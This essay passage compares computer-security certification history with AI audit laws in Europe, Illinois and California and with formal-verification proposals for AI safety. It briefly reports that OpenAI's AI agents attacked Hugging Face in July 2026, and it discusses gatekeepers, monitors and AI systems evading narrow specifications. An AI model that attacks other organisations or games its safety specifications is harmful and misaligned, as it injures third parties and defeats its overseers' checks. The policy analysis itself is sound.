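Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this power to computer security. The agency could require new transport aircraft, and older ones that received new avionics, to meet two "special conditions". In 2020 it was planning to add the conditions to its general regulations and publish guidance on meeting them, which would let manufacturers design for security from the start instead of dealing with it when they submitted a design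 for approval.

Orange Book vendors had also learned of requirements too late, and Schaefer thought the resulting uncertainty drove them away. Aircraft manufacturers could not leave in the same way, because they could not sell an unapproved airliner to someone else. Uncertainty about requirements probably does more damage to a scheme that vendors are free to leave.

Civil aviation also kept up demand for formal methods. In some versions of the Boeing 777, wiring connected the entertainment units at the seats with flight-critical computers, so the developers had to ensure that passengers could not interfere with the controls. They had a team try to break through the barriers between programs, a technique borrowed from the NCSC community, though they hired no evaluators from that community. In 1997, MacKenzie and Pottinger thought that safety-critical systems were replacing security as the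 leading field for formal verification.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that aviation regulators deal mostly with accidents. A crash is public, investigators look for its cause, and everyone in the industry wants to prevent the next one, but an agency whose secrets leak through a covert channel may never find out. Aviation regulators also judge software as part of a particular aircraft, whereas the NCSC rated products without knowing which computers their buyers would connect them to. Software assurance may be a small part of the price of an airliner, so manufacturers can absorb an expense that would have ruined a computer vendor. Avionics is good evidence that a binding requirement can sustain expensive assurance, but not that the Defense Department could have enforced one for general-purpose computers.

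### A small kernel without a mandate

A separation kernel divides one processor into partitions and lets them communicate only in ways the system's designers have allowed. It has no file system or user login, so there is much less to analyse than in SCOMP or the VAX kernel. If vendors had stayed away because the software was large and expensive to prove, separation kernels should have attracted many of them.

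NSA tried this in 2007, when it issued a protection profile for separation kernels. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) called it the first high-robustness product profile approved by the United States government. Green Hills earned a certificate under it for its INTEGRITY kernel in 2008, and said in 2020 that no other operating system had been certified under it.

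The INTEGRITY kernel had buyers before it passed its security evaluation. According to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008), Green Hills had developed it in 1997, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration had already certified it for particular uses, and it ran avionics in the B-1B bomber. Regulated markets had therefore helped to pay for the product, to which Green Hills added the security evaluation. Green Hills later listed the F-35 fighter and the C-130J transport among the aircraft that used it.

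NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. Its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes this to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" when vendors applied the profile to complex commodity platforms. Vendors had made similar complaints about the Orange Book. A buyer depends on the small kernel and also on the larger workstation around it. NSA still described separation kernels as sound design choices for security-critical systems, but it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems in general. It said it would concentrate on the evidence for a whole system in its setting.

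Two vendors disagreed about what the certificate was worth by 2020. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a competitor of Green Hills, told Aviation Today that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained the certificates since the withdrawal, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills conceded that this was "technically correct" for the certified version but called it irrelevant, because the company based new versions on it and gave customers updated evidence to the same standard. LOCK's developers had also supplied evidence directly to military customers instead of relying on a rating.

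The scheme produced one certificate in four years, which suggests that making a product smaller does not by itself create much demand for certification. This is only one case, and NSA may have ended the scheme before other vendors could finish. Buyers may still have cared about assurance, since those who needed it could get the evidence from Green Hills.

### Whether ratings predicted security

Buyers may also have ignored ratings for the good reason that rated products were not noticeably safer. In the late 1990s an industry grew up around finding and demonstrating flaws in commercial products. Lipner writes that its results showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others".

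He cites a 2008 conference talk for this and gives no figures. Flaw counts would need careful interpretation anyway, because they depend on how many people are looking. Suppose 100 researchers find 40 flaws in a certified operating system, and 5 researchers find 10 in an uncertified one. The certified system has four times as many known flaws, but only 0.4 per researcher compared with 2 for the other, so it could easily be the safer of the two. Researchers also tended to attack current versions, which evaluators had often not examined. The same caution applies to Jaenicke's statement that nobody had ever listed a public vulnerability in his company's avionics kernel, since few outsiders can get a copy to study.

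Lipner's claim is still plausible because evaluators and attackers looked for different things. A C2 evaluator checked that the required security features were present and worked as documented. An attacker might need only one programming mistake in the code that handles network messages, which nobody would find by reading a description of the design.

Some Common Criteria schemes were questioning the process by 2005. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a Johns Hopkins University computer scientist and prominent critic, said that evaluation had some benefit but was "not cost-effective". According to Lipner, the member countries eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. They moved towards profiles that narrowly specify a product's security features and list the tests for them.

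In March 2014 the United States scheme, the successor to the NCSC's, applied this reasoning to operating systems. Lipner reports that the scheme said broad evaluation of them did not improve security enough to justify the cost. Future evaluations would test only specified features. The scheme still certified operating systems, and NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) set out revised requirements. None of the 181 valid American certificates in July 2025 had an EAL.

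One weakness of narrow tests is that a profile can leave out most of what a product does. In February 2025 the American scheme began to require profiles to cover a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed" (quoted in atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*).

Poor prediction also helps explain the fate of high assurance, but mostly after 1990. Vendors were no longer starting new projects for B2 and above by the time the flaw-finding industry emerged. Bellovin's doubts after the 1988 Internet Worm show that a specialist could already suspect the problem, but not that customers did. The later evidence helps explain why governments had little interest in reviving broad evaluation.

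The evidence applies much less clearly to B3 and A1, because attackers mostly studied widely used products, which had low or middling ratings. A disappointing record at C2 is weak evidence of whether B3's small core or A1's design proof worked, and too few people owned SCOMP for its record under attack to settle the question. Still, evaluators at every class relied partly on design documents, and LOCK's successor had many flaws unrelated to multilevel security. A1 might have prevented leaks between classification levels better than C2 did while still leaving systems open to crashes and ordinary programming mistakes. NSA withdrew the separation-kernel profile, which required high assurance, but it gave practical reasons and did not claim that attackers had broken the certified kernel.

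### Certificates as a condition of sale

The comparisons most strongly support the explanations based on demand. Smart cards and separation kernels are both small, yet card makers have earned hundreds of certificates and only one operating system met NSA's profile. One difference is that some card makers cannot sell their product without a certificate. But cards also sell in far greater numbers, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the requirement from that of sales volume. A fairer test would compare cards that legally need a certificate with similar cards that do not, since the same laboratories could evaluate both.

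Current European practice is consistent with this reading. According to the abstract of ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference, manufacturers are giving increasing priority to new European regulations, particularly the Cyber Resilience Act. The speakers proposed to examine whether this was affecting the number of products certified. A company with a limited compliance budget will probably spend it first on what the law requires.

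These schemes give some support to the policy neglect explanation, but in a narrower form than its proponents usually argue for. Requirements worked where an authority could keep noncompliant products off the market and vendors could comply at a price their customers would pay. In 1990 the Defense Department could have refused to buy ordinary operating systems, but it could not have stopped IBM or Digital from selling them to everyone else.

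## Certification and audit of AI systems

Smart-card makers and aircraft manufacturers accept expensive evaluation because they cannot sell some of their products without it. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require checks on AI developers too, but the new rules differ in what must be checked. A government can approve each version of a model, have an auditor examine the company that makes it, or supervise the company continuously.

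Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January and in March lets it run programs on users' computers. If the law requires approval of each version, the company must have the changed chatbot examined again before releasing it. Under an annual audit, the auditor might not look at the change until December, and would mainly check whether staff had followed the company's own rules for such changes. A supervisor could demand test results in March if it knew about the change.

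### Who decides, and against what

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to approving individual products. Its strictest product rules apply to systems for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider does this itself for most of these uses, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

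The general-purpose models behind chatbots need no certificate under the Act. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*, a 2026 amendment also gives the Office sole authority over certain AI systems connected with very large online platforms and search engines.

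Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, companies that train such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already required similar disclosures but not an annual outside audit.

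California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. Under the first, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the second, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register with the same agency from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

The federal government has relied on promises. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and the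 news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged to match that commitment.

| Scheme | What it judges | Who decides | Criteria | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | A product | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Requirements in the Act | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
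| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | A developer and its models | The AI Office | Duties in the Act | At any time | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer | An auditor reports and the Attorney General enforces | Disclosure rules and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | An auditor's expertise | The Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | On application, then yearly reports | Suspension or loss of the designation |
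| California AB 1405 | An auditor's conduct | The Government Operations Agency | Rules on independence, competence and reporting | When someone reports misconduct | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | A developer's controls | An external auditor or evaluator and a board committee | Standards that the companies have yet to agree | During training and deployment | None |

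### A lead of seven weeks

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so there are no records of how long one takes. The NCSC estimated about a year for a C2 or B1 evaluation. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. If an AI evaluation also took a year, the lead would change about seven times before it finished.

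But a certificate doesn't become obsolete when its model loses the lead. A hospital may keep using a model for years after a rival overtakes it, and the evidence about that model remains just as good. The certificate's value to its holder depends on how soon the company replaces or changes its own product. Suppose three companies take the lead in turn, each for seven weeks. Each company then replaces its best model every 21 weeks, so if a 12-week evaluation started on the release date, the rating would be current for nine weeks. A year-long evaluation would finish after the company had replaced the model twice.

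Turnover can also understate the problem. A company may give its leading model new tools or weaken a filter without affecting its rank, but either change could invalidate the evidence behind a certificate. The index measures capability, and a small gain in capability may matter less to safety than a change in what the model is allowed to do. A better measure would count how often each developer makes a change that its evaluator would have to examine.

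If a company can sell its product while it waits, as most Orange Book vendors could, slow evaluation mainly makes the rating less useful. If it needs approval before it can sell, it loses sales. With a 12-week wait, the leading AI model would change once or twice before the company could release its own. The delay would harm the company less if all its rivals had to wait as long, which gives a compulsory scheme an advantage over a voluntary one. Companies would still have reason to release first in countries without the rule, and they could use new models internally while they waited.

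One approach is to audit the company instead of its models. An Illinois audit remains relevant after a new model is released, because the same staff and procedures may have produced that model. The company must also publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can deploy without waiting for approval, so it avoids most of the delay that Orange Book vendors faced.

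It also gives up the assurance that an outsider has examined the model now on sale. A company can follow sound procedures and still miss a dangerous ability. With one audit a year, seven leading models might be released and replaced between reports. The Illinois General Assembly partly filled this gap by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incident reports can help a supervisor limit further harm, but an evaluator who found the fault before release might have prevented the incident.

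Incremental review, which the NCSC's Ratings Maintenance Program allowed for C2 and B1 products, could keep an evaluation closer to the current version of a system. An AI developer could use it for filters, permissions and other ordinary code around a model. It is much harder to use for the model itself, because further training can change a great many of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A reviewer cannot read these changes like edits to a program and has to test the model's behaviour again.

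The rule for when to start a new review is another weak point. If a developer publishes a new risk assessment only when an update raises a model's score on a test of hacking ability by at least five points, four updates could each add four points, raising the score by 16, without triggering a new assessment. Comparing each update with the last assessed version would trigger one at the second update, when the total gain reached eight points. Illinois asks each developer to describe how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures, which gives the developer some control over how often it must report.

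Embedded evaluators could start work before a model is finished, as the NCSC's evaluators usually did with high-assurance products. They might also hear about changes that a company would not think to mention in an annual audit. But the more closely they work with developers, the harder it may be to stay independent. A company that lets them in voluntarily can also presumably ask them to leave.

### Criteria that companies help to write

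Orange Book vendors sometimes waited months for a ruling on what a requirement meant. The American AI laws avoid many of these delays by leaving the details to companies and auditors. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to describe its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions it will take when a model reaches one.

Two developers could use the same test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but promise extra safeguards at different scores, the first at 40 and the second at 80. If each releases a model that scores 60 and only the first adds the safeguards, an auditor can find that both kept their promises, even though the second released its model without precautions that the first considered necessary. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether 80 was a sensible threshold.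 Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare them, and a company that chose a much higher threshold than its rivals would have to defend it.

Auditors need judgement even to decide whether a company kept its promises, because they must determine whether it "substantially complied" and which deviations were "material". Auditors of company accounts make similar judgements, but they have had much longer to develop common practices. Auditors of AI testing may disagree a good deal about which deviations are material.

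California considered having the state write more of the criteria. A State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 describes two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceeded them. Under the final text, applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its designation criteria, but those criteria cover the auditor's competence and independence and do not set a required level of safety for models. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

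This flexibility is partly a sensible response to how little anyone knows about measuring AI risk. If the state had fixed a test in 2026, developers might have had to keep passing it even after researchers found a better one. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, whereas the NCSC's management refused to correct the Orange Book after August 1983. Working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, so the agency will probably hear objections before it settles the criteria.

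If verifiers use different tests, their results may not be comparable, and a developer can choose the verifier whose methods suit its model, as Common Criteria vendors could choose among laboratories. Schaefer's objection to letting buyers and vendors choose their own requirements applies here too.

The White House accord has the same difficulty. Business Standard reports that it specifies no single testing method and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The companies signed this accord on "Super Intelligence" before the government had defined the term. An executive order issued alongside the accord gave officials 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition.

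AI auditors may face less delay than the NCSC's evaluators did, mainly because nobody has to settle the hardest questions before a model goes on sale. A developer could still learn afterwards that the Attorney General disagrees with its auditor about what counts as substantial compliance. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so this uncertainty is unlikely to keep a large developer out of the market. It would matter more under a scheme in which a company could be ordered to stop selling its main product.

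### Who can do the work

The number of audits should be manageable at first. The Illinois audit rule applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model and have revenue above $500 million, and probably few meet both conditions. The NCSC had to examine a much wider range of vendors and products. But even a few difficult audits could occupy most of the qualified auditors, particularly if developers offer them better-paid jobs.

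Investigators may also need computing power they cannot afford. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack using about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the access for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

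This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and using a capable model may have been the only practical way to examine so much material. But an investigator who depends on the company under investigation for computing power could lose it when the questions become uncomfortable for the company. The choice of model carries a separate risk, because two models from one family may overlook the same things.

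The state laws would not clearly prevent this dependence. The Illinois law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. Neither rule clearly covers free computing time, because the developer is allowed to pay for the audit. An independent fund for evaluators' computing costs would help. A charge on large developers might pay for it, since Illinois can already charge them fees to cover the cost of administering its law.

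Limited access to evidence also constrains audits. An Illinois auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and make sensitive information harder to steal, but they also make it harder for a second expert to check the auditor's conclusions. California's AB 1405 at least requires auditors to describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence.

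Stricter independence rules could reduce the number of auditors further. AB 1405 bars a firm from assigning an employee to an audit if, within the previous 12 months, that person had worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The people it excludes may understand the client's systems best. According to CalMatters, an earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. This may make it easier to recruit auditors, but those who hope to work for the client later have a reason to avoid conflict with it during the audit.

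California also lets licensed accountants meet some requirements through their own professional standards, which makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the field. These firms have plenty of experience with internal controls, but their accountants' ordinary training doesn't prepare them to judge whether a test would reveal a model's ability to attack computer networks. The firms will therefore need to hire from the same small pool of specialists.

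Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web. They probably joined the panel that advises the AI Office. Public appointment makes such experts less dependent on developers' fees, but it does not make them a standing team of evaluators, and they would still need access to the developers' models.

### Why a developer would pay for an audit

Few Orange Book vendors expected a high rating to bring in enough sales to repay its cost. SB 813 has a similar problem, because nobody has to hire a designated verifier to develop or deploy an AI system in California. A developer might still hire one to reassure customers or insurers. It might also hope for an advantage in court, but after an injury a completed audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

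Earlier drafts offered certified developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification would at first have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The legislature then removed the presumption too.

The change could reduce demand for verification. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected loss of $10 million. Certification that halves that chance is worth $5 million to the developer. An audit that is merely one piece of evidence and reduces the chance by a twentieth is worth $500,000. The developer would pay $2 million for the certification but not for the audit. The legal defence would have created demand, but it would also have made it harder for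 people harmed by a certified model to win compensation. Verifiers would also have had a reason to be lenient, since each certificate would have been valuable to the client paying for it.

A legal duty to be audited creates demand for audits without weakening injured people's claims. Developers covered by the Illinois law will buy audits because they have to, whether or not their customers value them. Unlike "C2 by '92", the law does not let those it covers approve their own exceptions.

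However, a developer who buys an audit only to satisfy the law has little reason to choose a demanding auditor. An Illinois auditor may hope the developer will hire it again, whereas the NCSC did not depend on a vendor's approval for its next assignment. The law also sets one standard for everyone, so customers cannot tell which developers have done more than the minimum just by knowing they were audited. They would have to read the published report, and the developer may redact parts of it.

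The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the audit rule to apply, a $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue and a $3 million fine would be 0.6 per cent. Such a company takes in about $9.6 million a week, so if obeying its own framework delayed a release and cost it half a week's revenue, it would lose more than the larger fine. It would still have to consider its reputation, lawsuits, and the possibility that the Attorney General would find several violations at once.

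Levi and colleagues describe fines for failing to publish required documents, undergo an audit or report an incident, but they describe no power to block a model's release. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so its effect will depend partly on that office's budget and priorities. An auditor who finds a material deviation explains it and recommends improvements, and the developer must publish the report with any permitted redactions. For a company that sells to cautious customers, an embarrassing report may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

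A company that broke its commitments under the White House accord would face no legal penalty under it, but would risk criticism and perhaps a new law. The government has followed up on the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A deadline is easier to check than a general promise to use outside auditors, but the accord does not let the government fine a company that misses it.

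State laws could partly offset this weakness if they survive. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. Federal legislation could override the state audits before auditors learn to do them well. Developers therefore have some reason to delay spending on compliance, although the most expensive duties begin only in 2028.

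Europe has stronger powers, but it has postponed some of the rules it would use them to enforce. The European Parliament voted for the amendment on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July and gave businesses more time to comply with the high-risk requirements, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of those requirements had been due to apply on 2 August. A July 2026 National Law Review article gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

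The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The Air Force had dropped its C2 requirement for personal computers for a similar reason, but Europe has set new dates. Once the rules apply, European authorities will be able to order a noncompliant high-risk system off the market, a power the Defense Department never had over commercial computers.

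## Mathematical verification of AI systems

An auditor can confirm that a company tested its model as promised, but no set of tests covers every situation the model will encounter. Some researchers have therefore proposed a return to mathematical proof, which can cover every case if someone can describe the cases precisely enough. The Orange Book's class A1 required vendors to prove that a design followed a policy for protecting secrets. The newer proposals would require developers to prove the much broader claim that an AI system will not cause harm.

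### From proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. They relied on a difference between finding a proof and checking one. Finding it may take great ingenuity, but a simple program on cheap hardware can check it, and no machine can prove something false, however intelligent it is. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust. The plan runs roughly as follows:

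1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and methods.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the resulting software must and must not do.
3. AI writes software to meet the specification, along with a proof that it does. This is proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula introduced in 1998.
4. Computers check the proof before they run the software. A global standard would require powerful hardware to refuse any program without one.

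Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, to help write the software but not to be part of the finished product, because the workings of language models looked "far too messy" to verify easily.

Both men were among the 17 authors who generalised the plan a year later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of methods with three components:

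- *World model*: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about.
- *Safety specification*: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier*: a method of showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

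Under this framework, a network can stay in use even if nobody understands it, as long as the verifier approves each action before the network carries it out.

### A tank that must stay below 90°C

Suppose an AI system runs the heater of a chemical tank. The specification is that the tank must stay below 90°C. While the heater is on, the tank warms by 2°C a minute. A controller reads the temperature once a minute and switches the heater off if the reading is 86°C or more. The world model also assumes that the sensor shows the current temperature and that heating stops at once. The proof is short:

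1. If the heater is on, the latest reading was below 86°C.
2. The next reading comes a minute later, so the tank can gain at most 2°C before then.
3. The tank therefore stays below 86 + 2 = 88°C, which meets the specification.

Now suppose the sensor lags by three minutes, so each reading shows the temperature from three minutes earlier. The table covers the last minutes of a long period of heating.

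| Minute | Tank | Delayed reading | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9°C | 79.9°C | On |
| 1 | 87.9°C | 81.9°C | On; an immediate sensor would have stopped it here |
| 2 | 89.9°C | 83.9°C | On |
| 3 | 91.9°C | 85.9°C | On |
| 4 | 93.9°C | 87.9°C | Off |

The tank can approach 92°C while the reading is still below 86°C, and it heats for another minute before the controller reacts. The proof is valid, but it applies to a tank with a different sensor. A kernel could likewise follow the Bell–LaPadula rules exactly and still leak secrets through a file lock missing from the model.

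### Four things a developer might prove

A developer who claims to have verified an AI system could mean several things. The proof might be about the network that chooses a tank's heater settings, a controller that overrides that network, the tank's temperature, or a program that an AI wrote. Some of these have much more published evidence than others.

| Subject of the proof | Example for the tank | State of the evidence in 2026 |
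|---|---|---|
| A neural network | For every possible input, its chosen setting stays within a given range | Established methods for some networks, but not for large language models |
| Software, with AI doing the proof work | The program always switches off at the stated reading | Complete proofs for a set of contest problems |
| A surrounding controller | The heater goes off at the limit whatever the network chooses | Established methods for conventional control systems; a research aim for more complex ones |
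| Physical effects | The tank stays below 90°C | Models in development |

The software result comes from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026). VeriContest is a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, with theorems stating that programs meet their specifications. AI agents proved every theorem in it, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, accepted all the proofs using only its three standard axioms. Anyone relying on these proofs still has to assume that the benchmark's specifications describe the intended behavior and that the tool represented the Rust programs correctly in Lean. Contest programs are also far smaller than an operating system.

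Dalrymple and colleagues note that researchers have developed many algorithms that can prove that some neural networks meet a specification, usually one about their inputs and outputs. A proof about a whole language model is much further away. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that simplifies the task by treating the model's numbers as exact may not apply to the model that actually runs, because computers round those numbers.

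One proposed way around the size problem is a neural certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann gives the standard example of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If such a function exists for a power grid controlled by a neural network, the grid stays stable. AI would do the hard work of finding the function, and a small trusted program would check it. Ammann presents the approach as promising but gives no measured results.

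Engineers already have formal methods for verifying conventional control systems. Ammann's plans for more complex systems combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, and the proof would cover all three working together. The best precedent she cites for physical effects is HACMS, a United States military research programme that put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attack by testers, but that result concerned intruders, and nobody had proved that the helicopter would stay in the air. Even a proof about intruders depends on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

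### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the larger idea with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to build mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in industries such as energy and medicine. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions first. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

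The plan lasted less than two years. ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the specialised AI, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money into tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities.

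It also dropped the next round of physical demonstrations, although existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a less risky way to deploy AI than a general chatbot. Progress had since disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get a similar model without one. By May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

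ARIA cancelled the demonstrations for these reasons, not because physical guarantees had turned out to be impossible. But in doing so it gave up much of the evidence that would have shown whether such guarantees work. The team on one surviving project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and modelled their processes mathematically. It is working with companies on possible products.

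The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offered £20 million for this work, and the agency has since committed £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams on such projects work in eight-week cycles and prove key security properties under stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team then attacks each verified system. This should expose some mistakes that a proof cannot, because the attackers do not have to keep to the proof's assumptions.

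### What a world model leaves out

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it. A developer who proves that an AI system is safe according to a model must still convince other people that the model matches reality. He would rather the developer spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The tank example supports his objection, because the proof took three lines and the danger came entirely from an assumption about the sensor.

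Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, because an engineer who reads the assumption that a sensor shows the current temperature can test it by measuring the sensor's lag. But a designer who has never thought about lag may not write the assumption down.

They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it. This is less persuasive, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that no person can interpret.

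A better reply is to make the model pessimistic. For the tank, let r be the heating rate, m the sensor's lag, d the time between readings, and S the reading at which the heater goes off. The temperature then satisfies

T < S + r(m + d).

With a lag of up to three minutes, the tank stays below 90°C if S is no higher than 90 − 2(3 + 1) = 82°C. A designer who thinks the lag could reach five minutes would choose 78°C. Nobody can predict exactly how people will behave, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human actions and requiring the system to be safe under each of them.

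Pessimistic assumptions can make a system less useful. If a chemical reaction needs 80°C, a heater that stops at 78°C is safe but useless. A self-driving car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did might never be able to drive. Mandatory controls similarly lost some users because they blocked harmless work as well as leaks.

Designers can instead estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. If the tank's model has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of being wrong in any minute, the guarantee is 99.4 per cent for an hour, 87 per cent for a day and 36 per cent for a week. These are minimum figures, and the real chance of safety could be much higher. Because the guarantee weakens over time, the framework's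 supporters suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. The guarantee also depends heavily on ε, which is an estimate of errors that nobody has yet found.

Monitoring could catch some of those errors. If the heater starts on a cold tank, the model predicts a rise of 2°C after a minute. The delayed sensor shows no change, so a monitor can switch the heater off almost at once. But if someone turns the monitor on halfway through heating, the delayed reading climbs by 2°C a minute, exactly as the model predicts, and the monitor detects no error. A second kind of sensor would help. The system also needs a safe response when the monitor detects an error. Switching off is safe for a heater but not for a car's steering on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup.

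### What a specification leaves out

A temperature limit such as "below 90°C" can be specified without defining harm. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because the same advice can help one reader and injure another. Developers could use something easier to measure, such as whether an answer touches on a list of forbidden topics, but a system under strong pressure to achieve a goal may find answers that avoid those topics and still do damage. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines aim at it.

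They reply that most approaches to AI safety face this difficulty, and that future AI systems could suggest specifications and find cases that existing ones mishandle. They also see a political benefit, since regulators and the public could debate a written specification before anyone deployed the system. That would clarify where people disagree about what counts as harm, though somebody would still have to choose which definition to use.

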